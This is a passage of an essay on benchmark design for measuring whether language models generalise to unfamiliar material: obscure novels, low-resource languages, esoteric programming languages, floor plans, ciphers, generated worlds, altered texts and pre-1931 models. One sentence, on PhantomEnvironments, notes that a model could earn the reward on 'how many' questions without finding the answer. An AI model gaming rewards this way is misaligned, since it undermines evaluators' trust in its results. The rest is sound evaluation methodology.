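However, Project Gutenberg's texts are free to download, so the training corpus probably contains most of these novels. Drawing a novel at random mainly avoids the summaries, study guides, films and pictures based on a famous book. It does much less to avoid novels whose text the model has trained on.

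The researchers therefore included a control in which the models got only the title and author. The models had to summarise the novel with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. Without the text, scores for locations fell almost to zero, as they should if the task requires reading. Scores for summaries fell by only about a third. The time estimates were as good as before, so the time task, as scored here, hardly measures reading.

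Hamilton and colleagues see limited evidence of memorisation in this, but the summaries are still a concern. With the full text of the shorter novels, models mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while randomly paired outputs scored between 0.24 and 0.29. Two thirds of the full-text score is about 0.5, far above the random level. A model might reach that score by remembering the novel or by guessing a plausible plot from its title. The control can't separate the two, but it doesn't need to for estimating r (the chance of a right answer without reasoning), because r includes both.

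The greater weakness is that the test has no answers written by people. The researchers compared what a model wrote about the whole novel with what the same model had written about each chapter separately. This measures whether a model stays consistent as the text gets longer, which was the purpose of the study, but a model that misread every chapter the same way both times would score well. A tester who wants to find out whether a model understands an obscure novel could draw the title at random and pay readers to write claim pairs about it. This would cost considerably more than NoCha did, because the readers would first have to read a book they hadn't chosen.

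### A language with one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, has become the usual subject for testing whether a model can translate a language that barely appears in its training data. In the original test, by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, the model translates new sentences between Kalamang and English using a prompt that contains material from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the same test, describes the online material on Kalamang as essentially a single grammar book.

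The standard measure is chrF, which compares the short strings of characters in the model's translation with those in a reference translation. If P is the share of the translation's strings that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's strings that also appear in the translation, the usual form is

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

With P = 0.6 and R = 0.5, for example, the score is about 52. Anyone with a good reference translation can mark the test, because the calculation requires no knowledge of Kalamang.

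*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early scores for translation into Kalamang. The first study's model reached 45.8 with selected parts of the material, and a human linguist reached 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the entire grammar in its prompt, then reached 59.1. Gemini seemed to have learned the rules of a new language from a book, as a linguist would.

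Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the book in two. One part held the Kalamang sentences, words and phrases with their English translations, and the other the grammatical explanations. The next table gives the scores of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

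| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but the model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because across all their prompts the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. They also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

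The Kalamang scores are therefore good evidence that a model can use material in the prompt, but poor evidence that it can apply a grammar rule it has just read. Low coverage of the subject rules out the possibility that the model got a good score by remembering the answers, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt the model used. A tester can find that out by removing parts one at a time.

Later work mostly agrees. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, it scored 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with the example sentences and 58.2 with both. The last two scores are too close to distinguish on a test of this size. But the dispute is still open. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate other languages using dictionary entries, example sentences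 and grammar passages in the prompt, and rewarded it for high chrF scores. On five languages outside the training set, including Kalamang, its average score rose from 18 to 27. A copy trained directly on correct translations did better on the languages in its training set but fell to 9 on the other five. So a model can learn a general ability to use such material, although this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the grammar passages from that of the rest.

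Kalamang is becoming less suitable. Its grammar book, a dictionary of more than 3,000 entries and thousands of translated sentences are all free online, which made the test possible. The original test also has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction.

Shaw and colleagues found a better way to combine low coverage with good reference material. They chose Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria and its neighbours, but very little text online. Its main grammar is a 373-page book from 1981 that nobody had digitised. They scanned it, corrected the errors by hand, and had native speakers translate 2,000 newly written sentences. The models' training data can't include this version of the grammar or these translations, but it may include other Kanuri text, since Google Translate has supported the language since 2024.

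GPT-4.1 did far worse on Kanuri than on Kalamang, with chrF scores between 18 and 24. Low coverage doesn't explain the gap, because the models knew hardly any Kalamang either. The Kanuri test sentences were longer and more natural, and the model scored about 30 on simple sentences from a Kanuri handbook. A human linguist who used the same grammar and a dictionary scored 19.3 on one of the two sets of test sentences, nearly identical to the model's best score on that set. Without the linguist's score, a tester might have blamed the model for low scores on a task that is very hard for anyone.

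The reference translations were imperfect too. The native speakers disagreed about dialect and about which translation was most natural. In one case, a speaker translated an English sentence about a toad into Kanuri, and another speaker's translation back into English was about a salamander. Many acceptable translations would score lower on a measure based on matching characters.

### Esoteric programming languages

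Code is easier to check than translation, because a computer can run it. People invent esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles, so there is little code written in them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) introduced a test based on five of these languages. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer reads in several directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

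The test has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and a model has to solve each one in all five languages. Each problem has six test inputs, and a solution counts only if the program's output is exactly right for all six. The prompt includes documentation for the language but not the test inputs. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, so they were able to solve the problems themselves. This controls difficulty well, since only the language changes.

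Sharma and Chopra measured coverage by counting the repositories (code projects) tagged with each language on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Python had 684,596, about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as the Shakespeare language. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python, so the ratio depends heavily on how coverage is measured. A language can also have far less coverage than Python without being obscure. Brainfuck has about 2,000 tagged repositories, much more coverage than most novels have.

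In the first tests, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried the problems with five ways of prompting. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, only 11.2%, on Befunge-98, when it could see the errors from its failed programs and try again up to five times. The models solved problems only from the easiest quarter of the test. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

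Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported far higher scores for coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could run their code any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three solutions per problem. The study left out Unlambda because programs written in it ran too slowly.

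| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Agents also improved quickly. According to the EsoLang-Bench project page from March, the coding agent Codex had solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems with access to an interpreter, which runs the code. GPT-5.4 also worked through Codex in the later study, but the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

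#### What the low scores meant

Programmers who discussed the benchmark online objected that esoteric languages are hard by design. Many good programmers would also fail to write a sorting program in Brainfuck. Some suggested using an ordinary language that few people use, such as Ada or Odin, or inventing new languages to control for training data.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero, because models do well on very hard mathematics and on less common languages such as Rust. This is only a partial answer, since success in mathematics doesn't show that a model trained equally on Brainfuck and Python would do equally well in both. Sharma and Chopra concede that proving their explanation would take an experiment with an artificial language, where researchers control how much of the language appears in the training data.

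Scarcity also explains the scores poorly. If it determined them, models should have scored highest on Brainfuck and lowest on Shakespeare. Instead, they scored higher on Befunge-98 than on Brainfuck, which has twenty times as many repositories, and higher on Shakespeare than on Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra also place Whitespace among the three scarcest languages and Befunge-98 among the better-resourced ones, although their own count puts Befunge-98 lower. The clearest problem is that GPT-5.4 went from 0% on Whitespace in direct replies to 100% as an agent, without any change in its training data. It had apparently been unable to produce a long string of invisible characters in a direct reply, which is a much narrower failure than being unable to program in the language.

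#### How the agents succeeded

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. To add two numbers in Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. In Python, the model could name memory cells and reuse code, so it no longer had to keep track of every position in a long string of symbols.

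Sharma and colleagues then banned this method. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code, so the agents needed a familiar language, but it didn't have to be Python. Weaker models gained little from a written description of the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but 64 when it also got a library of helper code that contained no solutions, so it could evidently use the tools but had trouble building them. Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

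Whether the high scores count as generalisation depends on the claim. They are strong evidence that an agent can produce working programs in a language for which it has seen little code, but weaker evidence that the model can reason in that language. The score of 29 out of 80 is more relevant to the second claim. In both cases the model relied on well-covered material, including Python and standard solutions to standard problems. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages are formally out-of-distribution, since they can't inspect the training data of the strongest models.

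The test is still useful for comparing models. The six agents' average scores ranged from 11% to nearly 100%, whereas they all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test based on real Python projects. But the problems and test inputs are now public, and the top score leaves little room for improvement.

### Floor plans

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 apartments to test whether a model can arrange things in space. This was the most interesting part of Karpathy's experiment, and none of the tests discussed so far checks it. The model gets about 20 photographs of the inside of each apartment and draws its floor plan, and a program compares the drawing with a plan adapted from the apartment's listing. Photographs of kitchens and bedrooms are extremely common in training data, but the model is much less likely to have stored the layout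 of a particular apartment, even if the listing was online.

To make automatic marking possible, the drawing has to follow strict rules, with black walls, green doors and a red dot in each room. The program finds the rooms, ranks them by size and records which ones have a door between them. Half of the score is the overlap between the two sets of connections:

overlap = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

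The rest depends on things like the number of rooms and doors. The program identifies rooms only by their size rank, so it can penalise a small mistake heavily. Suppose an apartment has a living room, a bedroom and a kitchen, in descending order of size, and the living room has a door to each of the others. The true connections are 1–2 and 1–3. If a model draws every door correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the living room, the kitchen becomes room 1, the living room becomes room 2 and the bedroom becomes room 3. The connections in the drawing are then 1–2 and 2–3. Only one of the three distinct connections appears in both plans, so the overlap is 1/3 even though every door is in the right place.

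This happened to the human participant, who got all the connections right on a subset of 12 apartments but sometimes ranked the sizes wrongly. The human still scored well above every model.

The study also has a good baseline, for which models drew typical apartments without seeing any photographs. Like a closed-book quiz, this measures how well a model can score using only general knowledge of apartments. Most of the models from September 2025 did no better than the baseline, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 did only slightly better. Some of the low scores came from breaking the drawing rules. For instance, Google's image generator kept adding furniture. These scores are too old to describe current models, but the method still works.

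It also suggests a replacement for Bag End. A tester could take the plan of an ordinary house from a paper archive, write a description that specifies every room, door and staircase, and ask for a three.js scene. Anyone could then compare the scene with the plan, even if they had never heard of the house. To compare difficulty fairly, the tester could describe a famous building of similar size in the same detail. I would label the rooms by name instead of by size to avoid the problem in the example.

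### Problems that nobody has solved

The corpus can't contain the answer to a problem nobody has solved. Such a problem is useful for testing only if people can recognise a correct solution, as they can with many ciphers and with mathematical proofs.

In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had used AI to solve most of them since mid-September.

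A solution to a long enough cipher is easy to check, because a wrong key almost always produces nonsense. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how many letters this takes:

n = log2(K) / D

K is the number of possible keys, and D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how predictable its letters are, in bits per letter. A simple cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, so log2(K) is about 88. D is about 3.2 for English, and dividing 88 by 3.2 gives an n of about 28. A message much longer than 28 letters will therefore have only one sensible reading. More elaborate ciphers have more keys and need longer messages, so a short one may have several plausible readings.

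In mathematics, a judge can use a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026) describes how an AI system that month proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, and how the proof passed Lean's check. The judge doesn't need to follow such a proof to know that it is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean's notation means the same as the original conjecture.

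The formula for r shows how strong this kind of evidence is. Suppose a model without the relevant skill has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem correctly, and a skilled model has a one in ten chance. The skilled model is then about 100 times as likely to produce a correct solution. For the buildings in *Requiem for the Sun*, the ratio was about 16. A failure is almost no evidence either way, because the skilled model also fails nine times out of ten.

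It can be hard to establish that a problem has no published answer. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Tony Feng and colleagues, who gave an AI system 700 conjectures that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. The system addressed 13 of them, but for eight of those it found solutions already in print. Anyone using an "unsolved" problem should therefore search the literature both before the test and after the model succeeds.

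The models can't have memorised these solutions, because the solutions did not exist before. But these successes don't show that a model can work without relevant training data. Books on codebreaking explain how to count symbols and guess common words, and there are large collections of old letters to learn from. A model that writes a proof can draw on centuries of published mathematics and on existing Lean code. This fits the finding that training documents on how to solve a kind of problem help a model with new cases of it. Unsolved problems are also bad for measuring a success rate, because people mostly report the ones that AI solves, and there are no well-covered problems known to be equally hard to compare them with.

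The next table compares the options.

| Subject | Example | Why the model is unlikely to know the answers | How to check an answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New novels | Karpinska and colleagues | The book is newer than the training data | Claim pairs written by readers | Books soon stop being new, and most are in copyright |
| Randomly drawn old novels | Hamilton and colleagues | Few people have discussed them | Needs paid readers, since the study had no human answers | The text itself is probably in the corpus |
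| A language with little text online | Shaw and colleagues | The grammar was only on paper and the translations are new | Comparison with native speakers' translations | Good translations can differ from the reference |
| Esoteric programming languages | Sharma and Chopra | Little public code exists | Running the program | The languages are hard by design, and agents can work through Python |
| Apartment layouts | Petersson and colleagues | Few people have any reason to describe them | Comparison with the floor plan | Automatic scoring can punish small mistakes heavily |
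| Unsolved ciphers | AFP | Nobody has published a solution | Whether the key gives sensible text | Short messages may have several readings |
| Unproved conjectures | Aaronson | Nobody has published a proof | A proof checker | A failure is almost no evidence, and some "open" problems have solutions in print |

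## Making a subject unfamiliar: invented worlds, altered texts and restricted training data

A tester who can't find a suitable real subject can invent a world, alter a text that the model already knows, or use a model whose training corpus leaves the subject out. These methods give more control than searching for obscure novels, because the tester decides exactly what is new. But each also changes something besides familiarity, which can spoil the result if the tester doesn't allow for it.

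### Invented worlds

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a large set of documents about events that never happened. GPT-4o first wrote 100 "seeds", each a paragraph about one event. To vary the seeds, the prompt supplied a year and a few random words and ruled out time travel, space travel and other staples of science fiction. GPT-4o then expanded each seed into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and causes.

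From each sheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in all. For example, one event involves a sound-absorbing moat, and one question is where people first used it (the answer is Lake Ypsilon).

GPT-4o then tried to answer every question twice, once with the document and once without it. The researchers removed exact duplicates and the questions GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036 questions. A tester who uses this method should repeat the closed-book quiz with the model under test, which may be better at guessing than GPT-4o.

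Even after this filtering, a model could improve on the questions without learning the relevant facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents for two thirds of the events, mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary web text, then tested it on four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events in its training data. It rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on the events whose documents had been left out.

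Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns in the fictional documents. They couldn't identify those patterns, because the questions the model got better at had no unusual overlap in words or names with the training documents. Some questions were also easy to guess. For example, in a question about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, only one of the four options, Thomas Bright, is a person's name.

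The chance of a right answer without reasoning, r, can therefore be high even for a newly invented world. With r at 0.43 and the usual assumption that a skilled model works out 80% of the remaining answers, the skilled model is right 89% of the time, only about twice as often as an unskilled one. If the model has to write its own answers and r falls to 0.01, the ratio is about 80, so an invented world is a much better test without answer options.

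Machine-written fiction also tends to be repetitive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found many duplicate questions despite their careful prompts, and they suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they wanted. Some names look repetitive too. The entrepreneur behind a fleet of AI-driven ice cream carts is Lila Sorvino, and the wrong options for that question, taken from the answers to other questions, include Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. A model asked to invent a fantasy house will probably put the fireplace where most fantasy houses have one, and the model under test can then predict its position without reading the description.

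#### Worlds with computed answers

A program that draws the facts at random avoids this problem. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that creates a population of any size. It builds family trees, makes random pairs of people friends, and gives each person a birth date, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies. Fixed templates turn these facts into a short article about each person, with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer." The researchers also tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

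The program builds questions from templates too, and works out the answers in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. One question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. Suppose Ana watches birds, Ana's friend is Boris, Boris's sister is Clara, and Clara's son is David. The articles give only immediate family relationships, so the program needs a rule for nephews:

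nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y)

This means Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and Y is a son of A. Prolog finds Ana, then Boris, then Clara, and returns David. It also returns every other person who fits, so the answer key is complete and nobody has to mark anything by hand.

Fifty people form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2), and each pair can be friends or not, so the friendships alone allow 2^1225 different worlds, a number with 369 digits. A world of 100 people takes about a second to generate, so a tester can make a new one for every test and never publish it.

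Gong and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct (P) and the share of the correct answers that it found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With all the articles and some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 51% in worlds of 50 people and 41% in worlds of 500. When it had to look up articles one at a time, its score fell only from 39% in worlds of 50 people to 37% in worlds of 5,000. In the small worlds, models answered the easiest questions almost perfectly and got steadily worse as the questions required more steps. Since the people are invented, gaps in what the models had memorised can't explain the decline. These scores are from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

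Gong and colleagues leave it to others to test whether PhantomWiki resists memorisation. A model can't memorise the facts of a world that hasn't been generated yet, but it can learn the format. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses the PhantomWiki generator to train agents in one world of 1,000 people, then tests them in new worlds of 1,000 and 10,000. For a model trained this way, a new world is out-of-distribution in its people but not in its kinds of article, relationship or question. The paper leaves out "how many" questions because a model can too easily earn the reward for them without finding the answer.

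A similar generator could help with the problem that Karpathy's test raised. A program could choose rooms, sizes and doors at random, reject plans in which rooms overlap, and write one sentence about each room. The plan would then serve as the answer key. Template sentences are dull, though, and test only the simplest kind of reading. A tester who wants literary prose could have one person rewrite the description and another draw a plan from the rewrite, then use the rewrite only if that plan matches the original.

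### Altered texts

Altering a famous text takes less work than inventing a world, and the result still reads like a novel, but it is harder to keep consistent. In an example from Gong and colleagues, an editor who moves Mozart's birth to 2025 must also change an article on Beethoven that mentions a possible meeting between the two in 1787. The same problem arises in a novel whenever one chapter refers back to another.

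To reduce contamination, Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024) altered whole novels in three ways in *XL²Bench*. They translated the novels between Chinese and English, replaced model-listed names, places and times throughout the text, questions and answers, and inserted an unrelated short story as an extra chapter. They then compared one model's scores, those of InternLM2-Chat-20B, on the original and altered versions.

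| Task | Original | Translated | Names, places and times replaced | Story inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a chapter | 17.2 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Summarising the novel | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Describing a character | 22.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Counting the chapters | 53.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Ni and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the alterations work, but the last column makes this doubtful. Inserting a story leaves the original characters and plot in place, so a model that had memorised the novel could still describe its characters. Yet this score fell from 22.0 to 2.5, further than when the names were changed. The interruption itself may have lowered the score, or the questions added about the short story may have been harder. The study didn't test an altered version of a book the model hadn't memorised, so it can't separate these effects from the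 loss of useful memorised information.

#### A worked example

Replacing names is also often not enough to hide a famous book. In Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, the fisherman Santiago goes 84 days without a catch, then sails out alone and hooks a huge marlin. A tester might change the name, the sea and the fish but keep the plot and the 84 days: "Tomas had fished the Adriatic for 84 days and caught nothing. The next morning he rowed out alone and hooked a sturgeon longer than his boat."

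All the original names are gone, but a reader who knows the novel will probably recognise it, and so may a model. Suppose we ask a model on which day of his bad luck Tomas hooked the fish. The answer is 85 in both this passage and the novel, so a model can get it right either by reading carefully or by remembering Hemingway.

If the tester also changes 84 days to 61, the possible answers come apart.

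| Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 62 | The model read the passage and counted one more day |
| 61 | It found the number in the passage but didn't count the extra day |
| 85 | It used the day it remembered from the novel |
| 84 | It remembered the novel's number and didn't count the extra day |

The size of the change matters. If the passage said 83 days, the right answer would be 84, and the tester couldn't tell whether the model had counted correctly or remembered the number in the novel. The change also has to affect the answer. Changing the colour of the boat would make the text new but wouldn't show how the model found the day.

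With a longer extract, the tester has to look for other passages that depend on the number. In the novel the old man calls 85 a lucky number, a remark that would make no sense in a version with 61 days. As with the six-sided door, the tester should also run the edited passage with the original names, to find out whether the model recognises the story from the name Santiago or from the plot.

#### Changing the rules or the spelling

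A tester can also keep a familiar kind of task and change one of its rules. In base nine, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 65 in base nine, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is nine plus three, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine, written 10, and the answer is 103. A model that answers 92 has used base ten, the base of nearly all the sums in its training data.

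Researchers call these counterfactual tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on 11 of them, including arithmetic in unusual bases and chess with the starting positions of knights and bishops swapped. The models usually did better than chance but worse than on the ordinary versions. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule, a precaution any such test needs. Gong and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024, in which leading models did significantly worse on school mathematics problems after small or even meaningless changes.

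Neither result describes the models of late 2026. GPT-5.4, working as an agent, solved every problem in the programming language Whitespace, whose rules are nearly all unfamiliar. It could run and correct its code, whereas a model doing base-nine arithmetic in a single reply cannot check its answer this way. Anyone repeating a counterfactual task should therefore decide in advance whether the model may use tools.

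Contestants in a linguistics olympiad work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few words or sentences with translations. A model may already know the language, so in LINGOLY-TOO, a benchmark from 2025, Jude Khouja and colleagues respell the words by rules that keep the puzzle solvable but make the language hard to recognise. Models scored lower on the respelled puzzles than on the originals.

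In Turkish, for example, *kedi* means "cat" and *kediler* "cats", while *araba* means "car" and *arabalar* "cars". The plural ending is *-ler* after vowels such as *e* and *i*, which speakers make at the front of the mouth, and *-lar* after vowels such as *a*, which they make further back. Replacing each letter consistently could turn the four words into *mige*, *migevin*, *unupu* and *unupuvun*. The ending is now *-vin* or *-vun*, and its vowel still matches the vowels of the word. A respelling that mixed up front and back vowels would hide this rule and make the puzzle harder even for someone who had never heard of Turkish, so the people who do the respelling need to know linguistics.

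In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite well-known scientific discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, and ask models to find the solution again. A model may recognise a famous problem from its structure even if no telling word remains, and it may recognise the disguised novel in the same way.

#### Allowing for added difficulty

An altered task can be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. People, too, do arithmetic more slowly in base nine than in base ten. Respelled words give a model more tokens to process, and less familiar ones. A clumsy edit may leave a contradiction in the text, and an answer that is right in substance may score badly because the reference answer uses new names.

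One way to measure the extra difficulty is to make the same alteration to a book that the model doesn't know. Let F be the model's score on the famous book and F′ its score on the altered version, and let O and O′ be the same scores for the obscure book. Then

effect of memory = (F − F′) − (O − O′)

Suppose the alteration lowers the model's score from 80% to 55% on the famous book and from 50% to 42% on the obscure one. If it makes both books equally harder, memory accounts for the 17-point difference between the two drops. That assumption fails if either book's score was already close to zero or 100%, since such a score has little room to move. Another check is to give both versions to human readers who know neither book. If they also do worse on the altered version, at least part of the model's drop comes from the editing.

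### Training data that leaves the subject out

All the methods so far take a model whose corpus is unknown and look for something that isn't in it. Researchers can instead choose the corpus and train a model on it. The earlier experiments that removed relevant documents or controlled the frequency of country names did this for particular facts. Training a model only on old text excludes whole subjects, because nobody in 1913 could have written about the Python programming language or the United Nations.

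Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They also released the corpus, so anyone can search it for a subject.

Similar models exist for other periods and languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of pre-1918 Polish. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training data ends at various dates between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese whose training data ends in 1840.

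Current commercial models have learned a lot about both *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865) and *The Hobbit* (1937), but only the first can be in the training data of talkie and TypewriterLM, unless later text got in by mistake. A tester could give talkie Tolkien's description of Bag End, ask where the rooms are, and be fairly sure that the house wasn't in its training data. Talkie could answer in words, though it couldn't build the three.js scene.

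#### Checking that the subject is really absent

Later text gets into old corpora easily because libraries record wrong dates and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, donors' names and web addresses from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that the newest programs for transcribing scans, though more accurate than older ones, sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

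Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Later training can also bring in modern influences. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and the smaller version started to answer in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter: they built the replies in their instruction data from passages written before 1914, and rejected any reply containing a word that was neither in its passage nor on a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

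To check that their model kept to its cut-off date, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising it found short descriptions of dated events, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log2(P) / number of bytes

P is the probability the model assigns to the description, and one byte is roughly one letter. If a description of 100 bytes has a probability of 2^−120, the result is 1.2. Levine and colleagues used the same measure in a first attempt to study how well talkie anticipates the future. Both models predicted descriptions of events after their cut-off date less well than descriptions of earlier ones. This could mean that recent events involve less predictable words, so the measurement needs a comparison with a modern model, as *Lüshi-1840* points out. Luo and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, whose results changed little from period to period.

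An average over thousands of events can still hide a leak about one president. A tester who needs a particular subject to be absent from the training data should search the corpus for it, if the corpus is public, and ask the model about it directly.

#### What the models learned from the prompt

If a model has trained on nothing about computers, anything it can do in Python must come from the prompt and general abilities it learned elsewhere. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind a standard set of Python problems, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. Talkie and the smaller models improved slowly with size, but did far worse than modern models of the same design trained on web text. All their correct answers were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples.

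The most interesting success involved a simple code. The prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes the result. It copied the line and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but 100 attempts are a generous allowance. If a model has a chance p of getting a problem right in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 is

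1 − (1 − p)^100

When p is only 2%, this is 87%. A tester should therefore also report how often the model made the right change and how often it made other one-character changes.

Results in physics are similarly mixed. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), reports the closest attempt so far, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, described the photoelectric effect to it, and gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly produced plausible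 phrases in the style of old physics books and made no progress. Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because choosing to think about an elevator was part of Einstein's achievement.

An experiment with artificial data avoids the problem of leaks. 张 also describes work by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave a model the movements of many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it did not find the single law of gravity behind them all. Instead, it produced a different wrong law for each system. Because the researchers know exactly what the data contained, they can rule out that the model remembered a formula or that an example was missing.

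#### From small models to large ones

These models are too weak to show what Opus 5 could do without its knowledge of Tolkien. The next table gives the scores Luo and colleagues report on ARC Easy, the school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training data ends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43% |
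| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77% |

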